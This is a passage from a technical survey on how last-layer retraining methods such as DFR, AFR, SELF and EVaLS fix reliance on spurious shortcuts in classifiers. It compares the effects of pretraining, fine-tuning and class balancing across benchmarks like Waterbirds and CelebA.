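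Group DRO seems to work mainly by improving the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied DFR to networks trained with standard training and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, DFR took standard training from 68.9 to 91.1 percent and group DRO from 90.7 to 89.9 percent. On CelebA, it took standard training from 44.0 to 89.4 percent and group DRO from 90.6 to 91.1 percent. Across six datasets, no method that reweighted groups or classes during training kept an advantage of more than one or two points after DFR.

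### Why the learning order has no direct effect

Two networks can represent the bird equally well even if one relies on the background for most of training and the other relies on the bird from the first update. In that case they differ in the last layer, which DFR discards and retrains. If pretraining leads a network to use the bird first, the old last layer needs less correction, but DFR still works.

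Last-layer retraining is also much less sensitive to the length of training than Just Train Twice. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer at different points during standard training. On every dataset, worst-group accuracy with the new layer was close to its best within five epochs and stayed there, even where worst-group accuracy with the original layer declined.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. When the training set has no minority images, bird and background always agree, so the original and reversed tasks are the same. Starting from ImageNet weights, worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent for networks scored on the bird and 36.1 percent for those scored on the background. A network that always followed the background would have scored 0 percent on the first test and 100 percent on the second.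 The trained networks instead followed each feature on a large share of the images where the two conflicted. But when Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights on two-part images whose parts always agreed, those networks followed only the shortcut. The scores come from finished networks, so they can't show which feature was learned first, but they suggest that ImageNet weights make the bird about as available as the background.

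Learning order can still affect DFR indirectly. Once learned, a shortcut weakens the gradient towards the core feature, by the factor 4λ(1−λ) in the parity model. On a small dataset, the network may then never learn a good representation of the core feature, and retraining the last layer can't create one.

A core feature can also be decodable even if the network didn't learn it from the task. As a control for the two-part images, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digit shortcut alone, then fitted a new last layer to recognise the core feature. Accuracy was about 92 percent when the core feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, and 61 percent when it was a vehicle. For clothing and vehicles, networks trained on both parts with λ = 1 did no better than this control. At λ = 0.95 and 0.99, they did better than the control on all three core features, so a small number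 of counterexamples was enough for the networks to learn something about those features.

### How much pretraining contributes

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of ImageNet weights from that of training on the task:

| Representation | Waterbirds, original last layer | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, original last layer | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
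| Random weights, trained on the task | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights, frozen | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning adds only four points to what frozen ImageNet features achieve, and a network trained from random weights barely beats guessing. On CelebA, a network trained from random weights loses only three points, while one not trained on the task loses fifteen. CelebA is far larger than Waterbirds, and ImageNet covers birds much better than hair colour.

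The CelebA result shows that DFR doesn't depend on pretraining in principle. A small network trained from random weights on coloured digits gives further evidence. When the colour matched the label in 99.5 percent of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 0 percent with standard training and 80.4 percent with DFR. But digits are much easier to learn than birds, and the digit dataset is far larger than Waterbirds.

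Whether a network is pretrained matters more than how. Izmailov and colleagues compared ResNet-50s that started from random weights, supervised ImageNet weights, and weights from three self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins), which learn from ImageNet images without labels. After DFR, the network that started from random weights did much worse than the pretrained ones on Waterbirds and a satellite image dataset, but only somewhat worse on CelebA. Supervised pretraining did best overall, with the self-supervised methods close behind.

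Their experiment with BERT on MultiNLI also measured how well a linear classifier could detect the negation shortcut:

| Starting weights | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, detecting negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.0% | 45.4% | 94.9% |
| Pretrained on books and English Wikipedia | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Pretrained on multilingual Wikipedia | 62.1% | 72.0% | 83.9% |

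Pretraining made the relation between the sentences much easier to decode after fine-tuning, and the negation word harder. This is good evidence that pretraining can shift a representation towards the core feature, but it doesn't show which feature BERT used first.

### Frozen features

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary if the pretrained representation, or embedding, is good enough. Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) state a strong version of this view in their title, *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*.

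Izmailov and colleagues' results on Waterbirds support it. They took a ConvNeXt Large network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, and fitted only a last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 94 percent, and fine-tuning the whole network first raised it to just 94.3 percent. They point out that many bird types in Waterbirds are ImageNet-22k categories, and conclude that researchers shouldn't use Waterbirds as their main test of what a network learns in training, especially after large-scale pretraining.

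On other datasets, frozen features did worse than fine-tuned ones. The best frozen network on CelebA reached 88.3 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for the best fine-tuned network. On MultiNLI the gap was much larger:

| Language model | DFR on frozen features | DFR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

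The frozen BERT models did little better than guessing among the three labels. Training a model to fill in missing words evidently doesn't produce a representation that lets a linear classifier tell whether one sentence follows from another. DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type, did much better but still gained more than 20 points from fine-tuning.

Larger and better networks generally had better representations. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly in line with average accuracy. The best results were 97.2 percent on Waterbirds and 92.2 percent on CelebA. These networks all date from 2022 or earlier, and if the trend has continued, current image models should do at least as well on Waterbirds, mainly because they already recognise the birds.

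All of these results come from last layers trained on balanced data. A last layer trained on biased data can still learn the shortcut from frozen features, as Darbinyan and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning usually improves a representation for the task, but it can damage it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning with training only the last layer on ten datasets whose test images differ from the training images, for example sketches instead of photographs. On average, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on new images of the same kind as the training images (85 against 83 percent), but less accurate on the images that differed (59 against 66 percent).

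Their explanation starts from the fact that training a linear model can't change its response to directions that never occur in the training data. The same fact explained how inherited shortcuts survive fine-tuning. A small example shows how it can spoil good features. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b) and the correct answer is a + b. Pretraining has already produced the representation a + b, and the last layer multiplies it by a weight v that starts at zero. In all the training examples, b is zero.

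If training changes only v, v rises to 1 and the model is correct on every input. If training changes the whole model in very small steps, it also increases the coefficient of a, because that reduces the error too. Training stops with v = 0.79 and a coefficient of 1.27 for a. Their product is 1, so the model is correct on every training example. But the coefficient of b is still 1, so the two parts of the representation are on different scales, and the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

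This suggests fitting the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the error is already zero after the first stage, so the second stage changes nothing. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the two-stage method was 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the changed images and one point more accurate on the familiar ones. It also altered the representation 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

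Fine-tuning does worse only when the pretrained features are good and the change in the data is large. With an older pretraining method, or with test images very similar to the training images, fine-tuning could still do better. These experiments also don't involve a planted shortcut or balanced data, so they show one way fine-tuning can harm a representation, but not that this happens on Waterbirds.

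### The noise condition in Freeze then Train

Fine-tuning can also do harm through the shortcut itself. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) find in *Freeze then Train* that the outcome depends on noise, meaning how often a feature disagrees with the training labels. The shortcut's noise is 1 − λ, or 5 percent on Waterbirds. The core feature's noise comes from wrong or ambiguous labels, and they take it to be zero on Waterbirds.

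In their linear model, the training label is the core signal plus noise of variance η_c², and the shortcut is the label plus noise of variance η_s². At test time the shortcut consists of noise alone. The predictor with the lowest squared error in training mixes the two features, giving the core feature the share

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the shortcut the rest. Suppose that the network's representation is just this mixture. To restore the core signal to full strength, a new last layer has to divide by α, which also rescales the shortcut. The weight on the shortcut becomes

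(1 − α)/α = η_c² / η_s².

| Core noise η_c | Shortcut noise η_s | Core share α | Weight on the shortcut after rescaling | Squared error, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the second row, the new layer could reduce the error by rescaling less, but it would lose part of the core signal. Ye and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a two-layer linear network. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error with a new last layer after long training is at most 1 + η_c²/η_s² times the minimum. If the core noise is larger, they prove that the error can stay well above the minimum.

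So fine-tuning yields a good representation in this model if the core feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. The bounds don't depend on which feature the network learns first.

To test this, Ye and colleagues changed some of the labels in Waterbirds and CelebA, then compared accuracy after last-layer retraining for the original ImageNet features and the fine-tuned ones. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the labels were correct but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10 percent were wrong. Fine-tuning was already harmful at 6 percent label noise, just above the shortcut's noise rate of 5 percent. On CelebA, where they had set the shortcut's noise rate to 6 percent, fine-tuning still helped slightly at 10 percent label noise. This is consistent with the theory, which compares fine-tuned features with the best possible ones. ImageNet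 features are a weaker starting point for hair colour, so even impaired fine-tuning can improve on them.

Their method, Freeze then Train, protects part of the pretrained representation:

1. **Freeze.** Without using the labels, find the directions in which the pretrained representations of the training images vary most, and keep these as fixed features.
2. **Train.** Fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained network with standard training, and let it supply the remaining features.

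They then fit the last layer on held-out data as in DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when a quarter of the features are fixed. Ye and colleagues define the groups by background alone, because the labels may be wrong, so these figures aren't comparable with the DFR figures above.

| Wrong labels | Standard fine-tuning | Freeze then Train | Fixed features only |
|---|---|---|---|
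| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

Freeze then Train loses little accuracy when the labels are correct and resists noise well. But with 6 percent or more wrong labels, fixed features alone do at least as well, so the gains on Waterbirds may simply reflect how well ImageNet already covers birds. The method's average gain over standard fine-tuning was 0.3 points on CelebA and, across 25 combinations of noise levels, 4.1 points on two-part images of vehicles and digits. Wrong labels did much more harm to Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 93.3 to 78.6 percent even with a new last layer. One reason is that mislabelled images enter its error set and then receive extra weight.

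Kumar and colleagues' remedy of fitting the last layer first would probably not solve this problem. It prevents distortion caused by a poor starting layer, but in Ye and colleagues' model the problem comes from the training labels, which reward a mixture dominated by the shortcut.

### Skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. In the training set, 46 percent of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant images do. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

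| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR found many more of the malignant lesions but misclassified many more of the benign ones without a patch. Much of this looks like a shift toward predicting malignancy, because average accuracy over the two groups without patches rose only from 79.3 to 81.8 percent. On Waterbirds, the same authors report that average accuracy over the two minority groups rose from 79.7 to 91.9 percent, a real improvement in telling the birds apart.

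Le and colleagues also examined individual features in the representation by mapping which parts of an image activated them. Some responded to the lesion and some to the patch. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. DFR set 96 percent of all the weights to zero but gave some of these mixed features large weights. Le and colleagues conclude that the retrained network remains susceptible to the shortcut.

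Mixed features are a problem because a last layer can only keep or drop each one as a whole, unless other features can cancel the unwanted part. This is less of a problem on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A new last layer can therefore change the weight of one without much affecting the other.

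If standard training had taught the network that a patch means "benign", pasting patches onto malignant images should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy was about the same with and without them. After DFR, accuracy was higher on malignant images with a pasted patch than on those without one, and higher on benign images with a real patch than on those without one. The new last layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. If so, the balanced data introduced a new shortcut, which would support Le and colleagues' warning, though for a different reason from the one they give. They also caution that activation maps can be inaccurate and that results on this dataset may not apply to others.

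### Domains far from the pretraining data

Medical images are a hard case for DFR because pretraining and fine-tuning may both fail to produce a good representation. A network learns little from ImageNet about which lesions are malignant, so frozen features are unlikely to be enough. It then has to learn the core feature by fine-tuning on the biased data, where a shortcut can slow that learning or become mixed with the core feature. Medical labels can also be uncertain, which adds noise to the core feature. A hospital may also have few examples of the rarest group, and Le and colleagues' balanced set had at most 60 images per group.

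Izmailov and colleagues tested DFR on two datasets that look unlike ordinary photographs. On one, satellite images of buildings and land use grouped by world region, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4 to 41.6 percent. Part of this gain may come from the validation and test images being newer than the training images. Pretraining still helped on this dataset. Networks that started from random weights did poorly, and a ConvNeXt network pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 50.6 percent.

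The other dataset contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the affected patients already have a chest drain, which treats the condition and serves as a shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues measured the chance that the network ranks a random affected patient above a random healthy one, separately for patients with and without a drain. Retraining the last layer raised the lower of the two figures only from 68.8 to 71.6 percent. The labelled data contain no healthy patients with a drain, so the researchers couldn't build a fully balanced set and retrained on the whole validation set instead.

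These results may reflect a poor representation or too little balanced data, rather than a flaw in DFR's approach of retraining the last layer. Pretraining on a large collection of medical images might supply the missing features, and with enough training images, even starting from random weights can suffice, as on CelebA. Le and colleagues leave open whether the representation or the logistic regression is at fault. Fitting the last layer on a much larger balanced set would help distinguish the two, because if accuracy stayed low, the representation would be the more likely cause.

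ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape, and retraining the last layer only partly corrects this. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified objects by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images gave 81.4 percent.

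DFR also requires researchers to know the shortcut so that they can balance the data with respect to it. Păduraru and colleagues' method for finding shortcuts in a classifier's weights could suggest candidates, even when neither the training nor the validation data contain counterexamples. Researchers could then collect or generate counterexamples, as long as these don't differ from the existing images in some other way that the last layer can use.

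## Last-layer methods that infer groups from errors

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) needs the group label of every held-out example it uses. Several later methods also retrain only the last layer, but they choose or weight the held-out examples by a model's errors, losses or disagreements. They therefore depend on minority examples standing out in the model's predictions, and these examples could stand out less if a pretrained network uses the core feature well. However, much of these methods' success seems to come from balancing the classes.

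### What class balancing achieves on its own

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested the simplest version. They fitted a new last layer to half of each benchmark's validation set, sampling each class equally often. They used no group labels, even to choose settings.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
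|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training of the whole network | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, classes unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| DFR (groups balanced) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes also changes each group's share of the draws, because every group lies within a class. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so drawing the classes equally makes all four groups equal, as in DFR. On CivilComments, each group gets between 19 and 31 percent of the draws. On CelebA, blond men get only 3 percent, and on MultiNLI almost nothing changes because the classes were already about equal. This explains why, in the table, class balancing matches DFR on Waterbirds, comes close on CivilComments and falls well short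 on the other two.

Even a few minority examples can improve worst-group accuracy. In a CelebA test, LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 faces from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 61.1 percent with about two blond men, 78.2 percent with 23 and 88.7 percent with all 92.

LaBonte and colleagues then tried using the training data alone. They set aside 5 percent of it, trained the network on the rest with balanced classes, and fitted a new last layer to the held-out part. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.3 to 74.1 percent on CelebA and from 60.2 to 80.7 percent on CivilComments. It fell by three points on MultiNLI and hardly changed on Waterbirds, where 5 percent of the training set includes only about three waterbirds on land. They called this a "free lunch" because it needed no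 extra data or labels. They couldn't explain the gains, since both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

### Why retraining helps

Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which a network represents all the training examples of a class by nearly the same numbers, the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so the last layer would fit them at the expense of minority examples. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, because the network never trained on them. Gradient descent on those examples would move the last layer towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Under some conditions, that boundary also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

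Their experiments did not support either part of this explanation. They measured the spread of representations within classes relative to the spread between class averages, a ratio that reaches zero in full collapse. For BERT on CivilComments, calculating the ratio exactly would have needed more than 400 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it from a few random vectors, using about 4 megabytes. The ratio fell in the first few epochs, then levelled off and stayed well above zero even after more than three times the usual training.

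The margin explanation did no better. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data had a correlation of less than 0.3 with its test accuracy on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments. These are rough figures from three runs. The last layer still had not reached the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

Hill and colleagues then tested whether group balance explained the gains. They set the ratio of minority to majority examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for the first stage of training and for the held-out set. They kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer gave clear gains over standard training on all the data only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

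They also correlated worst-group accuracy after standard training with worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The average correlation was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On MultiNLI the coefficients ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, and on CelebA from 0.35 to 0.93. These coefficients are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares two curves over only five group ratios, and any two rising curves will correlate strongly. The change from gain to harm when the held-out set became less balanced is more convincing.

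The same account explains most of the "free lunch" from last-layer retraining. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by upsampling, which makes worst-group accuracy collapse during long fine-tuning on CelebA and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer recovered the accuracy lost in the first stage. Hill and colleagues found that a class-balanced last layer could match the best class-balanced network even when the first stage used a poor correction for class imbalance. When they balanced the classes in neither stage, retraining gave no clear gain on any of the four benchmarks.

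Balance may not be the only factor. In three combinations of first-stage and last-layer corrections, retraining the last layer beat every network trained in one stage by more than the spread between runs. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may matter too. They got similar results when they repeated the image experiments with a transformer, but all their networks were pretrained, so they did not test whether balance matters as much after training from random weights.

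### SELF: examples on which two models disagree

Class balancing leaves minority examples scarce on CelebA and MultiNLI. To find more of them, LaBonte and colleagues proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF):

1. Run the finished network and a second model on the held-out examples.
2. Select the 20, 100 or 500 examples on which their outputs differ most.
3. Obtain class labels for those examples and continue training the existing last layer on them, drawing the classes equally.

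In the version that worked best overall, the second model is an earlier checkpoint of the same network. Another version uses the true labels instead of a second model, so it selects the examples with the highest loss. All versions use some group labels to choose settings.

| Examples selected by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
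| Loss of the finished network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Disagreement with the earlier network | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Random selection did about as well as disagreement on CivilComments and nearly as well on Waterbirds, where class balancing already makes the groups roughly equal. Disagreement had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. On CelebA the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

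High-loss examples were sometimes too difficult to be useful. On CivilComments, 51 percent of them came from the worst group, compared with 24 percent of examples chosen by disagreement, yet retraining on them gave much lower worst-group accuracy. The retrained last layer classified only 0.4 percent of them correctly. On MultiNLI it classified only 0.2 percent correctly, although worst-group accuracy improved. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that a network can't fit such examples without changing its representation.

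Disagreement has another advantage. On CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy falls during training, the earlier network was better on the minority than the finished one, but disagreement can reveal minority examples in either case. LaBonte and colleagues show why with a model whose score is a weighted sum of the core feature and the shortcut, plus irrelevant features. Let the core feature contribute with size c and the shortcut with size d, and suppose that between the two networks an amount Δ of weight moves from one feature to the other. The score then changes by

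- |c − d| · Δ for a majority example
- (c + d) · Δ for a minority example.

With c = 1, d = 0.8 and Δ = 0.5, the majority score changes by 0.1 and the minority score by 0.9. The direction of the weight shift doesn't matter, so the method does not require the network to learn the shortcut first. But the network's relative reliance on the two features must change during training. If a pretrained network used them in the same proportions throughout, Δ would be zero and disagreement would not distinguish the groups. The total weight on the two features must also stay constant, because if both weights grew by the same amount, majority scores would change more than minority scores.

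### AFR: weights from the probability of the correct class

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) keeps all the held-out examples but gives more weight to those that the finished network predicts badly. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network on 80 percent of the training data and retrain its last layer on the other 20 percent. (The first author is Shikai Qiu, not the GuanWen Qiu of the parity analysis.) Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

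β · exp(−γp),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and γ sets how strongly the weights favour badly predicted examples. The factor β is one divided by the size of the example's class, so it balances the classes. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

Suppose γ = 4, the network gives every majority example p = 0.9, and 5 percent of the examples belong to the minority. If we leave out the class factor, a minority example at p = 0.1 has exp(4 × 0.8) = 24.5 times the weight of a majority example. The table shows what happens as the network gets better at classifying minority examples.

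| Probability of the correct class, minority | Weight relative to a majority example | Minority share of total weight | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5 | 56% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 28% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 15% | No |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 7% | No |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 5% | No |

At p = 0.6, AFR still triples the minority example's weight, while a method that relies only on errors would treat it like any other correctly classified example. So if a pretrained network uses the core feature early, AFR's signal fades gradually instead of disappearing once the predictions are correct.

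AFR also doesn't require stopping the first model early. Even if the network has memorised its training examples by the end of training, its errors on held-out examples can reveal that it still relies on the shortcut, whichever feature it learned first.

Starting from pretrained networks, AFR reached 90.4 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 82.0 percent on CelebA and 73.4 percent on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, every value of γ that Qiu and colleagues tried between 0 and 30 improved on standard training. At γ = 4.4, the four groups had 23, 15, 31 and 31 percent of the total weight, so AFR came fairly close to balancing them without using group labels.

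Hill and colleagues therefore interpret AFR as implicit group balancing. At γ = 0, AFR reduces to class-balanced retraining. Qiu and colleagues found that this setting alone considerably raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so not all of AFR's gain comes from identifying badly predicted examples.

On CelebA, no value of γ brought the groups close to balance. The network did worst on blond men and second worst on another group 14 times as large, which must be blond women. AFR and Just Train Twice weight examples using only class and prediction, so they must give the same weight to a man and a woman in the same class with the same predicted probability. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weighting possible from class and prediction, and it couldn't balance the groups either. Using the true groups with the same held-out data gave up to 86 percent worst-group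 accuracy, four points more than AFR.

### EVaLS: both ends of the loss ranking

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, try to do without group labels altogether. Their method, EVaLS, splits the validation set in two. It takes the k highest-loss and k lowest-loss examples in each class from one half and fits a new last layer to them. The high-loss examples should come disproportionately from the minority and the low-loss ones from the majority.

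EVaLS uses the other half to choose k. It divides each class into two parts according to the network's predictions, using EIIL, the group-inference method described earlier. It then picks the k that gives the highest accuracy on the worst part. A variant, EVaLS-GL, uses true group labels for this step.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the comparison by Ghaznavi and colleagues, who took some of the figures from earlier papers.

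| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 66.4% | 47.4% | 64.8% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | – |
| EVaLS-GL | Choosing settings | 89.4% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| SELF | Choosing settings | 91.6% | 83.9% | 70.7% |
| DFR | Retraining and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

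The CelebA result is impressive, since class balancing alone gave LaBonte and colleagues only 73.7 percent. The Waterbirds result is less impressive, since they had already reached 88.0 percent by retraining on the evenly split validation set without selecting examples or balancing classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues did not apply the full method to CivilComments or MultiNLI because EIIL barely separated the groups there. In the toxic class of CivilComments, the minority's share differed by only 0.8 percentage points between the two inferred parts, compared with 50.5 points in the waterbird class.

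Loss-based methods can help when researchers don't know all the shortcuts. Ghaznavi and colleagues made two-part images with two shortcuts and gave DFR the labels for only one. When the unlabelled shortcut, a colour, agreed with the class 95 percent of the time, worst-group accuracy over both shortcuts was 36.8 percent with standard training, 42.7 percent with DFR and 51.2 percent with EVaLS, which is loss-based.

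### Does loss still rank minority examples higher after pretraining?

For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the answer is yes on Waterbirds and CelebA. Ghaznavi and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. In the table, a positive score favours the correct class. The last two columns are estimates that assume a decision boundary at zero and, like their theory, normally distributed scores.

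| Minority group | Mean score, minority | Mean score, majority of the same class | Minority misclassified | Chance that a minority example has the higher loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 6.8 | 19.2 | 14% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.6 | 11.4 | 36% | 85% |
| Blond men | −1.0 | 6.4 | 55% | 77% |

The error estimates for blond men and waterbirds on land are close to the worst-group error rates that Ghaznavi and colleagues measured. The classifier gets most minority birds right, so a list of its mistakes would miss them. Within a class, though, a minority bird usually has a higher loss than a majority bird, as the kernel model predicts for early training.

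When the minority group is small, a method can rank its examples well and still select mostly examples from other groups. By the same estimates, the network misclassifies 16 percent of blond women. The CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, so the errors would include about 460 blond women and 100 blond men.

AFR's weights can also become nearly equal even when the losses still rank the examples well. Suppose a pretrained network gives majority examples a score of 10, which is a probability of almost 1, and minority examples a score of 4, which is a probability of 0.982. At γ = 4, the minority examples would get only about 7 percent more weight than the majority examples. EVaLS would still select the minority examples because it uses only the order of the losses.

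Mislabelled and unusually hard examples cause more trouble as the network improves. The table shows each group's share of the total weight, again without the class factor, for a hypothetical set of 1,000 held-out examples: 50 from the minority, 930 correctly labelled majority examples at p = 0.9, and 20 mislabelled majority examples at p = 0.1.

| γ | Minority share, if minority p = 0.1 | Mislabelled share | Minority share, if minority p = 0.6 | Mislabelled share |
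|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 46% | 19% | 10% | 31% |
| 8 | 70% | 28% | 4% | 89% |

Raising γ helps the minority despite the wrong labels when the network follows the shortcut (p = 0.1). If the network already classifies the minority correctly (p = 0.6), no value of γ raises the minority's share much above 10 percent, and a high value puts nearly all the weight on the mislabelled examples. This problem could arise in practice, because Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels. It could also affect EVaLS, because mislabelled examples would be the first to enter its high-loss set.

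None of these studies compares the loss rankings of pretrained networks with those of networks trained from random weights. CelebA would suit this comparison, since a network can learn hair colour reasonably well from either start. Researchers could train the same network both ways and deliberately change a few percent of the held-out labels. They could then measure how often a blond man has a higher loss than a blond woman, and how many of the highest-loss faces are mislabelled.

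Researchers could then fit the last layer separately with AFR's weights, with the same weights shuffled among the examples of each class, and with weights that balance the true groups. Shuffling preserves the class balance but removes any link between an example's loss and its weight. If the shuffled weights did as well as AFR's, the gain would come from class balance. If AFR's weights beat the shuffled ones when the network was trained from random initialization but not when it was pretrained, pretraining would have removed the information that made the losses useful for weighting.

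The scarcity test suggested earlier for Waterbirds would help to show whether blond men's high losses come from the shortcut at all. Here, the test would use data with equally few blond men but no link between gender and hair colour.
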